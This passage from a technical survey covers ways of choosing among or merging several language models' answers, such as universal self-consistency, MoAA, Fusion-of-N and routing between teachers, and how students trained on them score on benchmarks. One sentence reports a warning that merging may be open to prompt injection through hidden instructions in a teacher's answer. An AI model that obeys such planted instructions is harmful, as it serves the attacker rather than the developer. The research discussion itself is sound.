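The prompt doesn't define "consistent", so the model has to infer what agreement means for each kind of answer. Answers to a mathematics problem agree if they have the same final number. Agreement between lists is less clear. In one example, the question is where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. One answer names Japan, China and the United Kingdom, another Japan, China and India, and a third Japan, China, Saudi Arabia and India. No two lists match, so a vote on whole lists would be tied. The model chose the answer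 whose countries appeared most often across the pool. This rule is sensible, but it counts against any answer that includes a correct country the others missed.

Summaries agree if they report the same main points, even in different words. Programs agree if they do the same thing. The usual way to check this is to run them and group those with the same output, but with USC the model only reads the code.

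### Results with eight answers

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, or of truthful answers for TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a common misconception. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones from competitions. BIRD-SQL tests database queries, and ARCADE tests Python code. The model was Google's PaLM 2-L for mathematics and TruthfulQA, and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo for code. The last column gives the score of a selector that always picks the best of the eight answers.

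| Test | Greedy answer | Random answer | Counted votes | USC | Best of eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 85.7 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| MATH | 30.8 | 28.0 | 37.9 | 37.4 | 57.2 |
| BIRD-SQL | 42.4 | 41.9 | 45.6 | 45.5 | 53.3 |
| ARCADE | 26.0 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 30.1 | 40.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 62.1 | 62.9 | – | 67.7 | 93.8 |

Universal self-consistency (USC) did about as well as counting votes wherever counting was possible, including on code, where counting votes required running the programs. On TruthfulQA, where the answers were too varied to count, USC raised truthfulness by 5.6 points over greedy decoding. With gpt-3.5-turbo, the gain was smaller, from 79.8% to 82.5%.

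The last column shows how much any selector based on agreement can miss. On one MATH problem in five, the pool contained a correct answer but USC returned a wrong one. The gap on TruthfulQA is even larger, but probably overstated. A fine-tuned model, about 90–95% accurate, judged truthfulness, and if it mistakenly passed even one of the eight answers to a question, the pool counted as containing a truthful answer.

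For summaries, asking for the most detailed response worked better than asking for the most consistent one. On GovReport, a set of long government documents, USC raised ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a human summary, from 38.8 to 40.2, while choosing the most detailed summary raised it to 42.4. On television transcripts, the scores were 30.6 for greedy decoding, 31.7 for USC and 33.0 for the most detailed summary. This may be because a point that appears in only one summary makes that summary more detailed but less consistent with the others. Asking for the most detailed answer to a factual question could do harm, since invented details also make an answer more detailed.

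### The order and number of answers

Language models sometimes favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To test for this, Chen and colleagues shuffled the answers into five random orders. Accuracy on GSM8K averaged 89.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and truthfulness on TruthfulQA averaged 68.3% with a standard deviation of 0.6. They concluded that order had little effect.

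This is true of the scores, but the test can't show that the model chose the same answers each time. All eight answers were random samples from one model, so no position was more likely than another to hold a good one. Even a selector that always took the first answer would have about the same accuracy in every order. Position matters more in a pool from several teachers. If a developer always lists teacher A first, a selector that prefers the first position will favor teacher A. Shuffling the answers separately for each question would prevent this.

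The choice of selector also affects position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it is generally more severe in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that larger models and longer reasoning reduce it considerably.

Adding more answers did not always help. TruthfulQA and BIRD-SQL scores kept rising, but summaries of television transcripts stopped improving after five answers, and accuracy on GSM8K was lower with sixteen answers than with eight. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt and with counting, problems that a vote-counting program does not have. They recommend using about eight answers.

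Wu and colleagues tested USC by putting 30 answers into one prompt and telling the model to consider only consistency and "not pass judgement on the quality or correctness of the response". USC improved on greedy decoding, but by less than MBR with the judge model discussed earlier. MBR with the judge compares only two answers at a time, so it doesn't need such a long prompt.

### How well a model counts votes

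On the mathematics tests, USC agreed with the counted vote more often than either method was correct. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that consistency is easier to judge than correctness. However, a randomly chosen answer can also belong to the largest group more often than it is correct. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, sampled ten answers per question and measured how often a selector chose one from the largest group. On MATH with Llama 3.1 8B, a random choice did so 64.2% of the time, although the model solved only 39.4% of the problems with a single answer.

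Compared with random choice, USC was not a very good vote counter:

| Test and model | Random choice | USC | Latent self-consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2 | 72.2 | 94.3 |
| MATH, Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7 | 91.1 | 99.2 |
| MMLU, Qwen3-8B | 95.4 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3 70B | 77.4 | 86.5 | 94.1 |

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B chose a majority answer slightly less often than random choice would have. These figures may slightly understate USC's performance, because Oh and Lee ask for the "most consistent and plausible" answer in the prompt they print. A model could follow that prompt and still choose a different answer from the majority because it rated that answer as more plausible.

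On MATH, miscounting lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 52.5% with counted votes to 44.8% with USC. The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell only from 68.6% to 68.2%, so a developer with a strong selector loses little accuracy by using USC.

Having a small model choose among a stronger teacher's answers improved accuracy only slightly in *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025). When Llama 3.1 8B chose among five answers from GPT-4o, average accuracy on seven reasoning tests was 69.4%, compared with 68.4% for a random answer. When Llama chose among its own answers, the average rose from 43.4% to 48.4%. GPT-4o's answers may have agreed more often, which would leave less to gain.

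### Comparing learned embeddings

Latent self-consistency, the method in the last column of the table, uses a program to do the counting. It adds six trained "summary tokens" to the end of each answer and averages the model's internal representations at those positions. The result is the answer's embedding, a list of numbers meant to capture its conclusion. The program then compares every pair of embeddings and selects the answer with the highest average similarity to the others, giving extra weight to close matches. The method is therefore a form of minimum Bayes risk selection with a learned utility function.

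Oh and Lee trained only the summary tokens, using groups of about ten answers to the same question. Training moved the embeddings of answers closer together if they reached the same conclusion and further apart if they didn't. It required no answer key, because the labels recorded only which conclusion each answer had reached.

On short answers, the method averaged 72.3% with Llama 3.1 8B, about the same as counting votes (72.2%) and higher than USC (67.7%). On longer answers, it scored 65.2%, slightly above USC's 64.8%. It added at most 0.9% to the computing time, while USC added between 7% and 18%.

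Much of this saving comes from reusing computations that the model made while writing its own answers. If the answers come from several teachers, one model would first have to read them all. A separate embedding model could be used instead, since it needs only the texts. An ordinary embedding model reached 43.9% on MATH. After training on groups of answers in the same way, it reached 50.4%, close to the 52.6% of latent self-consistency.

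### What the selected answer leaves out

On the Australian pools, a selector that judged agreement perfectly would choose Canberra in Pool 1 and Sydney in Pool 2, just as a vote on meaning does. A selector that counts more accurately is therefore more certain to discard a correct minority answer, while one that miscounts can also discard the correct answer in Pool 1, where the majority is narrow.

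Errors in counting occasionally improve accuracy. On TruthfulQA, Llama 3.3 70B was right 50.6% of the time with USC and 48.8% with latent self-consistency, although USC followed the majority less often. Oh and Lee attribute such cases to biases in how the selector chooses. A model that knows the capital of Australia might likewise choose Canberra in Pool 2, despite being asked for the most consistent answer. The developer couldn't tell this from a miscount, because USC returns only the chosen answer's number, without a vote count or a confidence score. The developer also can't keep only the questions with large majorities, a filter that made training on counted votes more stable.

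Comparing answers by meaning need not put an unusual phrasing at a disadvantage. In Pool 1, USC could select "Parliament sits in Canberra", and the student would be trained on that exact wording, though the other two wordings would be discarded.

When several answers agree, choosing among them doesn't change a test score, but it does affect a student that imitates the whole text. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the task is to count the three-digit numbers of the form "ab5" that are divisible by 3. Two of the answers shown correctly reach 30, but one lists all the pairs of digits while the other gives the final sum with hardly any explanation. The first is a much better text for a student to learn from.

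### Merging the parts that agree

Fine-grained self-consistency looks for agreement between parts of answers. In *Integrate the Essence and Eliminate the Dross*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model read five answers, extract what most of them had in common and write a new answer from it. They tested this method with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, again without training a student.

On HumanEval, a test of Python programming, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 69.8% of the problems with a randomly chosen answer, 70.5% with USC and 74.5% with the merged answer. For GPT-4, the figures were 82.5%, 86.1% and 87.1%. When GPT-4 compared summaries of news articles, it rated the merged one best for 54.0% of the articles and the one chosen by USC best for 26.5%. On MATH, merging did slightly better than counting votes with GPT-4 (56.0% against 55.5%) but worse with GPT-3.5-turbo (39.5% against 41.9%).

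Wang and colleagues also grouped the HumanEval problems by how many of the five programs were correct. The table shows how often each method returned a correct program in each group.

| Correct programs | Random choice | USC, GPT-3.5 | Merged, GPT-3.5 | USC, GPT-4 | Merged, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 of 5 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 27.9 | 16.6 | 29.1 |
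| 2 of 5 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 51.7 | 55.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 70.0 | 87.2 | 82.9 |
| 4 of 5 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 97.2 |

When only one of the five programs was correct, USC did worse than random choice, as expected of a method that favours agreement. Merging did better than random choice and sometimes produced a correct program when all five were wrong. The percentages are rough because HumanEval has only 164 problems. Merging's improvement may not come from agreement alone, since a model that writes a new program has another chance to solve the problem and can use its own knowledge.

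One of their examples suggests that the model doesn't always choose details by how many answers include them. Of five summaries about tennis player Andy Murray's upcoming wedding, three said it was on Saturday. The merged summary left out the day but described Murray as a two-time Grand Slam champion, which only one summary had mentioned. It reads well and covers more facts than most of the originals, but counting votes for each fact would have kept Saturday.

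Like USC, merging has difficulty with long prompts, and its accuracy also fell with sixteen answers. Wang and colleagues therefore tried keeping only the five of ten answers that shared the most words with the others, which raised GPT-3.5-turbo's HumanEval score from 74.5% to 75.5%. This filter may drop answers that are phrased unusually. In Pool 1, two of the three answers with the most word overlap are Sydney, so filtering could give the merging model a wrong majority that the original pool did not have.

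### Training on the most consistent answer

Few researchers have trained a student on free-text answers chosen for their consistency. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues did so in *Semantic Voting* (2025), using embeddings instead of asking a model to choose. They sampled 64 translations or summaries from one model, grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings and kept only the largest group. They then trained the model with DPO to prefer the most central answer in that group over the least central one.

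Six small models improved in nearly every test. For example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's BLEU score for German-to-English translation rose from 16.4 to 20.2. When Jiang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, training made the models worse in nearly all cases, which is good evidence that the ranking itself contained useful information.

This training leaves out correct answers that fall outside the largest group. Within the group, an unusually phrased answer is likely to be the least central, so DPO would train the student to avoid that phrasing, as it does with MBR rankings.

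*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) tested USC as a source of rewards. Qwen3.5-9B was trained on its own answers to two free-text tasks, with the model selecting the most consistent answer. Accuracy rose from 55.3% to 56.8% on describing a person's intention in a video, but fell from 44.7% to 41.4% on PrefEval, where the model had to give advice that respected a user's preferences. Both results are averages of three training runs, and the PrefEval scores varied by more than the 3.3-point fall.

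The three parts of PrefEval are more informative. When users had stated their preference explicitly, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 62.3%, though the runs varied widely. It fell from 39.2% to 33.9% when the model had to infer the preference from users' choices, and from 39.7% to 27.9% when it had to infer it from a persona. Accuracy rose where most of the model's initial answers were right and fell where most were wrong. Training on consistency would produce this pattern if it reinforces whatever most of the model's answers already do, but three tasks are too few to establish that it does.

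Ong and colleagues did much better with a reward that ignores how many samples gave each answer, which raised accuracy on PrefEval to 75.4%. For each pair of different answers, a fixed copy of the model writes tests, such as whether the conversation contains a remark that supports one over the other, and then checks the conversation against them. The method suits this task because the evidence is in the conversation. A question about the capital of Australia contains no such evidence, so the model would have to rely on what it learned in training.

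## Merging several teachers' answers with a language model: MoAA and Fusion-of-N

MoAA and Fusion-of-N, two later systems, use a language model to merge answers from several different teachers, then train a student on the merged text by ordinary fine-tuning. The merging experiment in the previous section combined repeated answers from one model and did not include training a student. Both papers also report results for students trained on the one answer that a reward model scored highest, so they compare synthesis directly with selection.

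### From ranking answers to rewriting them

Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-BLENDER*, collected answers to the same instructions from 11 open models. Vicuna came first most often, but on only 21% of 5,000 instructions. Their system, LLM-Blender, therefore first uses a small ranking model to compare the answers in pairs and predict which is better. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, then writes a new answer based on the three top-ranked ones.

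ChatGPT judged the results by comparing answers in pairs. The best single model had an average rank of 3.90, where 1 is best. Always taking the system's top-ranked answer improved this to 3.20, and merging its top three improved it to 3.01, so most of the gain came from ranking. Both parts of the system were trained on instructions with reference answers, so a developer without trusted answers could not train them the same way.

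*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the trained parts with a prompt. Six models answer a question, then each reads all six answers and writes a new one. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat merges the new answers into one. The merged answers won 65.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while GPT-4o won 57.5%. When Qwen picked one of the answers instead of merging them, the win rate was considerably lower. The paper used this method only at inference time and did not train a student.

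### A merged answer as a training target

Running six large models in layers for every question is slow and expensive. Several of the same researchers therefore used merged answers to train a small model that could then answer questions on its own. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) call this method Mixture of Agents Alignment (MoAA) in *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*. WizardLM-8x22B, Qwen2-72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B each answer every instruction, and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat merges the four answers in a single step.

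The merging model receives the instruction, the numbered answers and a prompt taken from Mixture-of-Agents. The prompt calls for a single "refined, accurate, and comprehensive reply" that does more than copy the answers. It includes a warning that some of the information in them "may be biased or incorrect", but no rule for handling contradictions between them.

The instructions came from two public collections, about 61,000 from UltraFeedback and 5,000 from UltraChat, which contains longer conversations. Producing merged answers for UltraFeedback cost about $366, compared with $429 for answers from GPT-4o alone. The main student was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which could already follow instructions.

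### Five models, four kinds of training data

The most useful experiment in the MoAA paper changes the aggregator and keeps the student, the instructions and nearly all the teachers the same. For the comparison, all five models, including the one that merges, wrote their own answers. One student trained on all five answers to each instruction, another on one chosen at random, and a third on the one that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest.

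Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a judge model to compare the student's answers with GPT-4's, but on 500 difficult requests from real users. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers out of 10.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 22.33 | 19.5 | 8.01 |
| All five answers | 27.23 | 26.7 | 8.17 |
| One at random | 25.30 | 26.4 | 8.19 |
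| Highest reward score | 35.62 | 38.6 | 8.36 |
| Merged answer | 43.77 | 40.8 | 8.33 |

Training the student on all five answers instead of a random one gave it five times as much text but barely improved its scores. Selecting a good answer helped much more. Merging's advantage over selection came mostly from AlpacaEval 2.0, where it scored 8.15 points higher. It scored only 2.2 points higher on Arena-Hard and slightly lower on MT-Bench.

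The size of the improvement over the original model is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, the same untrained Llama scores 26.06 on AlpacaEval 2.0, 28.0 on Arena-Hard and 8.34 on MT-Bench. By those figures, training on all five answers slightly lowered the Arena-Hard score, and merging didn't raise the MT-Bench score. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparisons between trained students.

The experiment's setup may also have favored merging. Wang and colleagues tried several combinations of models and chose one whose merged answers had balanced scores on these same three benchmarks. The choice of merging model made a large difference. With the same four teachers, the merged answers scored 63.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0 when Gemma 2 27B did the merging and 45.3 when Llama 3.1 70B did. Wang and colleagues don't describe a similar search for the best reward model.

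Training on merged answers nearly doubled the Llama student's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, but the results were less favourable on tests with answer keys. The student's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.9% on HumanEval, the Python test, and by two or three points on MMLU and MATH, although it rose on graduate-level science questions. The instructions contained little mathematics or code, so the declines may be ordinary forgetting, which another kind of target might also have caused.

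### Merging judgements as well as answers

In MoAA's second stage, several models judge the student's answers instead of writing their own. The student writes five answers to each of 6,000 instructions. Three models compare the answers in pairs, and Qwen2-72B merges their assessments into a verdict on each pair. The student then trains with DPO on its best and worst answers.

This raised the Llama student to 57.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 48.3 on Arena-Hard. Merging the assessments contributed little to the gain, since the student reached 56.8 and 48.8 when Gemma 2 27B judged the answers alone. The HumanEval score fell further, to 53.5%.

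### Whether a pool can improve its strongest member

If merged answers are better than every teacher's own answers, a developer could train the best teacher on them. Wang and colleagues tested this with three small models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They used Gemma, by far the strongest, to merge the three models' answers, and then trained it on the merged text. Its score rose from 48.5 to 54.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 40.6 to 44.0 on Arena-Hard and from 8.49 to 8.78 on MT-Bench.

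They regard this as evidence that open models could keep improving without a stronger teacher. It does show that a student can outperform every model in the pool. But they didn't try merging several answers from Gemma alone, so Gemma may have improved just by revising its own answers, with no help from the two weaker models.

Quality also depends heavily on which of the same three models does the merging. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the merged answers scored 56.6 when Gemma merged them, 30.7 when Llama merged the same teachers' answers, and 26.8 when Mistral did. The Llama and Mistral scores are well below the 48.5 that Gemma scored without merging. A weak merging model can thus produce an answer much worse than the best one in its prompt.

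### Merging in eleven languages

Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, tested a similar method, Fusion-of-N, with newer models and more languages. Their five teachers were Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's 111-billion-parameter Command A, which also merged the answers. They used 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, translated into nine languages.

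A program first shuffles the answers. The merge prompt then tells Command A to compare them, note the strengths and weaknesses of each, and write a new answer. This answer should combine the best parts, avoid the weaknesses and "sound natural to a native speaker". In preliminary tests, Khairi and colleagues found it important to tell the model to discard the worst parts as well as keep the best ones.

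The main student was another model with 111 billion parameters. The baseline for merging was best-of-N, in which an in-house reward model selects one of the five answers. For two of the tests, the training data also included questions on geography and mathematics, for which the teachers wrote out their reasoning as well as their answers.

| Test of the student | Before training | Best-of-N | Merged |
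| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended requests (win rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 22.8 | 43.8 | 46.3 |
| Translation from English (XCometXL, a learned metric) | 82.0 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Geography questions (% correct) | 47.2 | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.2 | 90.5 | 89.2 |

Merging scored one to three points higher on three of the four tests. Either method produced most of the improvement over the untrained student, so the choice of aggregator mattered less than having good teachers.

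The advantage on open-ended requests is also uncertain, since it was measured by comparing each student with Gemini. When GPT-4o compared the two students' answers directly, the student trained on merged answers won more often than it lost in only two of eleven languages, Spanish and Italian. On average, it won 48.6% of comparisons and lost 50.9%. Khairi and colleagues describe the two students as mostly on par.

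With a smaller student of 7 billion parameters, merging gained half a point on translation, but the student trained on best-of-N answers won more direct comparisons in every language. The Fusion-of-N paper suggests that the small student needed more tuning because it started as a base model without instruction tuning.

Merging did much better at inference time. When Command A merged five of its own answers, GPT-4o judged the result better than the best-of-N answer in every language. In translation into German, Russian and Chinese, the merged text scored higher than the best of the five translations, picked using a human reference, which no selection method could have done. The advantage seems to shrink when a student is trained on a fixed set of examples.

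### Facts and final numbers

The geography questions provide the best evidence that merging can improve the content of answers, because Khairi and colleagues checked the answers against a list of correct ones instead of relying on a judge's preferences. On the training questions, the five teachers were right 40.5% to 48.9% of the time. The best-of-N answers were right 49.8% of the time, and the merged answers 58.6%.

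Command A, which merged the answers, had the lowest accuracy of the five when it answered alone. Its own knowledge can't explain the result, so it must have used information from the other answers. In some cases it may simply have followed several teachers who named the same place, without knowing the place itself. Khairi and colleagues didn't compare merging with a vote, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the result came from counting matching answers and how much from judging which answer was right.

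The merged training answers were 8.8 points more accurate than the best-of-N answers, but the student trained on them was only 1.8 points more accurate on new questions. A smaller gain is to be expected, because learning the correct answer to one geography question often does little to help a model answer another. The student gained most in Swahili (4.4 points), a language that Command A doesn't officially support, and lost 1.6 points in Hindi.

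Merging gave its weakest results on mathematics, both at inference and in training. Khairi and colleagues suggest that questions with a single answer may not suit merging, and that reward models have had a lot of training on mathematics. A model can combine parts of several summaries or pieces of advice, but when the candidate answers are 12 and 15 it has to select one, and a specialised reward model may do that better. Khairi and colleagues also suspect that the models had seen some of the mathematics questions in earlier training, which makes this result harder to interpret.

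Merging answers well seems to require a more capable model than recognising a good answer does. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, merging worked worse than having the same model grade each answer separately and taking the best. With larger models, merging worked better than grading, and going from 27 to 111 billion parameters raised the merged answers' win rate by another 5.5 points.

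### Sending each prompt to one teacher

A developer can also use several teachers without combining their answers. In *Multilingual Arbitration*, Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues (2025) chose one teacher for each prompt and trained the student on that teacher's answer. They compared three ways of choosing. Fixed routing sends every prompt in a language to a teacher known to be good at that language. Reward-based routing has every teacher answer and keeps the answer with the highest reward score, the same as best-of-N. Learned routing uses a small model to predict from the prompt alone which teacher would score highest.

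The student was Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model, and it trained on 70,000 prompts in seven languages. GPT-4 compared this student's answers with those of another student, for which a randomly chosen teacher had answered each prompt.

| Routing | Won against random routing | Lost | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | 52.7% | 29.8% | 161 |
| Reward-based | 56.2% | 25.6% | 164 |
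| Learned | 46.4% | 33.0% | 243 |

Learned routing needs only one answer per prompt, so with nine teachers it takes about a ninth as much compute as reward-based routing. But it improved the student much less. Against a student trained only on answers from Gemma 2, the best single teacher, the student trained with learned routing won 45.0% of comparisons and lost 43.6%, while the one trained with reward-based routing won 49.3% and lost 38.5%.

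The difference is probably due to the methods' inputs. A router that sees only the prompt can learn that a teacher is good at Turkish or geography, but it can't detect that the teacher has named the wrong capital in a particular answer. A reward model scores the answer itself, so it might detect the error.

On multiple-choice and sentence-completion tests with known answers, the differences nearly disappeared. The student averaged 58.4% before training, 59.1% with random routing, 59.5% with reward-based routing and 59.9% with fixed routing.

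### What model judges reward

Most of the large improvements in this section come from tests in which one language model judges another's answers. Such judges tend to prefer longer answers, and merging encourages these because the prompt asks for a comprehensive reply and supplies several answers to draw on. In a more detailed evaluation of Mixture-of-Agents, merging improved the scores for correctness and completeness but made the answers slightly less concise.

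The effect of length is easy to see on AlpacaEval 2.0, which reports both an ordinary win rate and a length-controlled one. The length-controlled rate estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answer if both answers were equally long.

| System | Ordinary win rate | Length-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WizardLM-8x22B alone | 62.3 | 51.3 |
| Mixture-of-Agents, merged by Qwen1.5-110B | 59.8 | 65.1 |
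| Mixture-of-Agents, merged by GPT-4o | 78.7 | 65.7 |

WizardLM alone scored higher on the ordinary rate than the mixture merged by Qwen, but controlling for length reversed the order. It also removed nearly all of the 19-point gap between GPT-4o and Qwen as mergers, so GPT-4o's apparent advantage came almost entirely from longer answers.

The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures for MoAA are length-controlled, so length is unlikely to explain its lead over the chosen answer. Wang and colleagues report that length-controlled scores have a 0.98 correlation with human rankings of models. This is a good reason to trust the benchmark for comparing whole models, but weaker evidence that the judge would detect one wrong fact in a well-written merged answer. Neither Khairi and colleagues nor Odumakinde and colleagues describe a length correction for their win rates. In the routing experiment, though, the student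 with the longest answers gained the least, so length alone doesn't explain the judge's preferences.

Judges can also favour answers from their own model or its relatives. Odumakinde and colleagues cite earlier work on this bias as their reason for using separate models to route prompts and to judge the students. In the MoAA experiments, such a bias would probably have disadvantaged the student trained on merged answers, because the judge came from OpenAI and that student's teachers all came from other developers. That student still beat one trained on GPT-4o's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, though not on MT-Bench.

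Khairi and colleagues looked for the same bias in their merging model, Command A, and found that its own answers supplied the largest share of the merged text. When they removed these answers from the pool, DeepSeek-V3 supplied the most, and the reward model also ranked it next. They conclude that Command A favoured answers for their quality and not just because they were its own. This conclusion is reasonable but not conclusively shown, because the reward model also came from Cohere and may favour the same kinds of answers as Command A. They also found a small position bias, with the first two answers in the prompt contributing most.

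Style is harder to correct for than length. A merged answer often has headings, a confident opening and a tidy conclusion, and a judge may reward these along with the facts. Neither the MoAA paper nor the Fusion-of-N paper compares merged answers with the same content in a plainer style, so the size of this effect is unknown. Results on tests with answer keys limit how much the content could have improved. MoAA's student did worse on most of these tests, while Fusion-of-N's student scored 1.8 points higher than best-of-N in geography and 1.3 points lower in mathematics.

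### Several teachers or the best one repeated

In Li and colleagues' experiment, described in the first section, merging six answers from the strongest model worked better than merging one answer from each of six models. They repeated the experiment with three specialised models, each the best at one of three tests: MMLU for general knowledge, CRUX for predicting what short Python functions do, and MATH. Qwen2-7B, the general-knowledge specialist, merged six answers to each question. The tests have answer keys, so the scores don't depend on a judge's preferences.

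| Answers | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, from the best specialist for the test | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Six from mixed models, best of 13 mixtures per test | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Six from the best specialist for the test | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |

On code and mathematics, every mixture did worse than a single answer from the right specialist. Some of the loss came from the merging model. Even when all six answers came from the mathematics specialist, Qwen2-7B's merged answers were less accurate than the specialist's single answers. When the specialist merged its own answers, accuracy rose to 69.8%.

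In more than 200 experiments, Li and colleagues found that merging was more sensitive to the quality of the answers than to their variety.

The original Mixture-of-Agents paper had found that mixing models was better. When Qwen1.5-110B merged the answers, answers from six different models scored 61.3 on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 56.7 for six answers from one model. Li and colleagues suspected that the single model was a weak choice, and the original paper's figures support them. In tests of each model as the only source of answers, Qwen1.5-110B scored the same 56.7, but WizardLM scored 63.8, so the strongest single source beat the mixture there too.

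Khairi and colleagues reply that mixing worked much better in their experiments. On 1,000 prompts, merging answers from all five teachers won 65.4% of comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Flash, while merging five answers from DeepSeek-V3 won 59.0%. But they describe DeepSeek-V3 as weaker than Command A on these prompts, and they didn't test repeated answers from the strongest teacher, which Li and colleagues recommend. Their other results are stronger evidence for mixing. When they replaced Gemma 3 27B with a version about a seventh of its size, the win rate fell only from 65.4% to 65.0%, so one weak teacher did little harm.

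These findings are compatible if the benefit of mixing depends on how much the teachers differ in quality. The models in the first experiment of Li and colleagues differed widely, and the weak ones' answers made the mix worse than the best model's answers alone. The teachers in the geography experiment scored within nine points of each other and evidently had different knowledge. A developer with no trusted answers can't use test scores to identify the best teacher, as Li and colleagues did.

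### What happens to a claim that only one teacher makes

A merging model can keep a claim that only one teacher made, whereas voting would almost always drop it in favor of an alternative that several teachers share. In an example from the Mixture-of-Agents paper, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". In the excerpts shown, only WizardLM's answer mentions that the song spent 12 weeks at the top of the American charts. Qwen, the merging model, included this in its merged answer. Qwen also drew heavily on its own earlier answer, so a merging model may be more likely to keep claims it made itself.

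The chart record was easy to include because nothing in the other answers contradicted it, and a false detail from one teacher is easy to include for the same reason. Suppose five answers each contain two true details and one false one, and no detail appears twice. Selecting any one answer gives the student two true details and one false one. A merging model that keeps 40% of everything gives it four true and two false. The merged answer has twice as many details, but the same proportion are false, and a judge who can't spot the false ones would probably prefer it. Merging improves reliability only if the model keeps a larger share of the true details than of the false ones. For example, if it keeps half of the true details and a fifth of the false ones, the student gets five true and one false.

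When the teachers' answers contradict each other, the merging model has to choose between them. In Pool 2 of the Australian example, it can write "Canberra" despite the majority if it can identify the capital on its own. Otherwise it may follow the three "Sydney" answers, and the correct minority answer is lost from the target, as it would be after a vote. The MoAA and Fusion-of-N prompts both include instructions to be accurate, but neither provides new information about which answer is accurate. A later section covers models trained specifically to recognise correct minority answers.

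The merging model can also include conflicting answers in one reply, such as "The capital is Sydney, although some sources give Canberra". This includes the right answer, but a student trained on it will still give Sydney first. Unlike a soft target, it also teaches the student one fixed, hedged reply.

The result can be worse when the answers don't plainly contradict each other. A parliament need not sit in the capital, so a merging model could write "The capital is Sydney, while Parliament sits in Canberra". The sentence reads smoothly and includes something from every teacher, but it uses a correct answer to support a wrong one.

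Merging also exposes the student to deliberate manipulation by a teacher. Khairi and colleagues warn, though they didn't test this, that merging may be more vulnerable than best-of-N to prompt injection, in which an answer contains hidden instructions for the model that reads it.

### One text from several voices

Khairi and colleagues compared the merged text with the teachers' answers character by character and found that most of it came directly from the teachers, with only a small part new. Even when Command A merged five answers from the much smaller Aya Expanse 8B, more than 80% of the text matched the originals.

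The merged answer is still a single text, so the student learns only one opening and one arrangement of the points. In the paper's example, the teachers are asked whether a comedian can benefit from interacting with the audience. Of the four teachers' answers shown, three begin with "Absolutely" and Qwen3's begins with "Yes". The merged answer opens almost exactly like Qwen3's and arranges points from several teachers under a common set of headings.

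A student trained on all five answers would see every version, including the worst ones. Routing is in between, because each question has one answer but different questions have answers from different teachers. With merging, the same model writes the final version of every answer in the training set, so its habits can affect all of them. Neither the MoAA paper nor the Fusion-of-N paper measures how varied the students' answers were after training.

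For Pool 1, a good merged answer might be "The capital is Canberra, the seat of government, where Parliament sits". It contains everything the three correct teachers wrote, whereas selecting one teacher's answer would leave some of that out. But a student that imitates the merged answer doesn't learn that "Parliament sits in Canberra" would have been acceptable by itself. Jayalath and colleagues instead use the merged answer as a reference for scoring answers that the student writes in its own words.

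## Scoring against a merged answer: Compute as Teacher

Compute as Teacher (Jayalath et al., first published September 2025, revised May 2026) is a scoring method in which the student generates its own pool of answers. It therefore needs no outside teachers or trusted answers, but it uses an outside judge for open-ended questions.

### From eight answers to a reward

At each training step, the student writes eight answers to a question. A frozen copy of the student from before training merges them into one answer, the pseudo-reference. It is prompted to find common themes, reconcile differences and preserve the key insights of every answer. For mathematics, the prompt also includes a warning against discarding "unique or contradictory insights", which should help minority answers.

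The merging model receives the eight answers but not the question. Leaving the question out discourages the model from ignoring the answers and solving the problem from scratch. In a preliminary test, including the question changed accuracy by only 0.004.

For a mathematics problem, a program then compares each answer's final result with that of the pseudo-reference. For an open-ended question, the frozen copy is prompted to turn the pseudo-reference into five or more specific yes-or-no criteria that make a high score very hard to achieve. GPT-4o then judges each answer against each criterion, and the reward is the share of criteria that the answer meets. With five criteria, this takes 40 short judgements per question.

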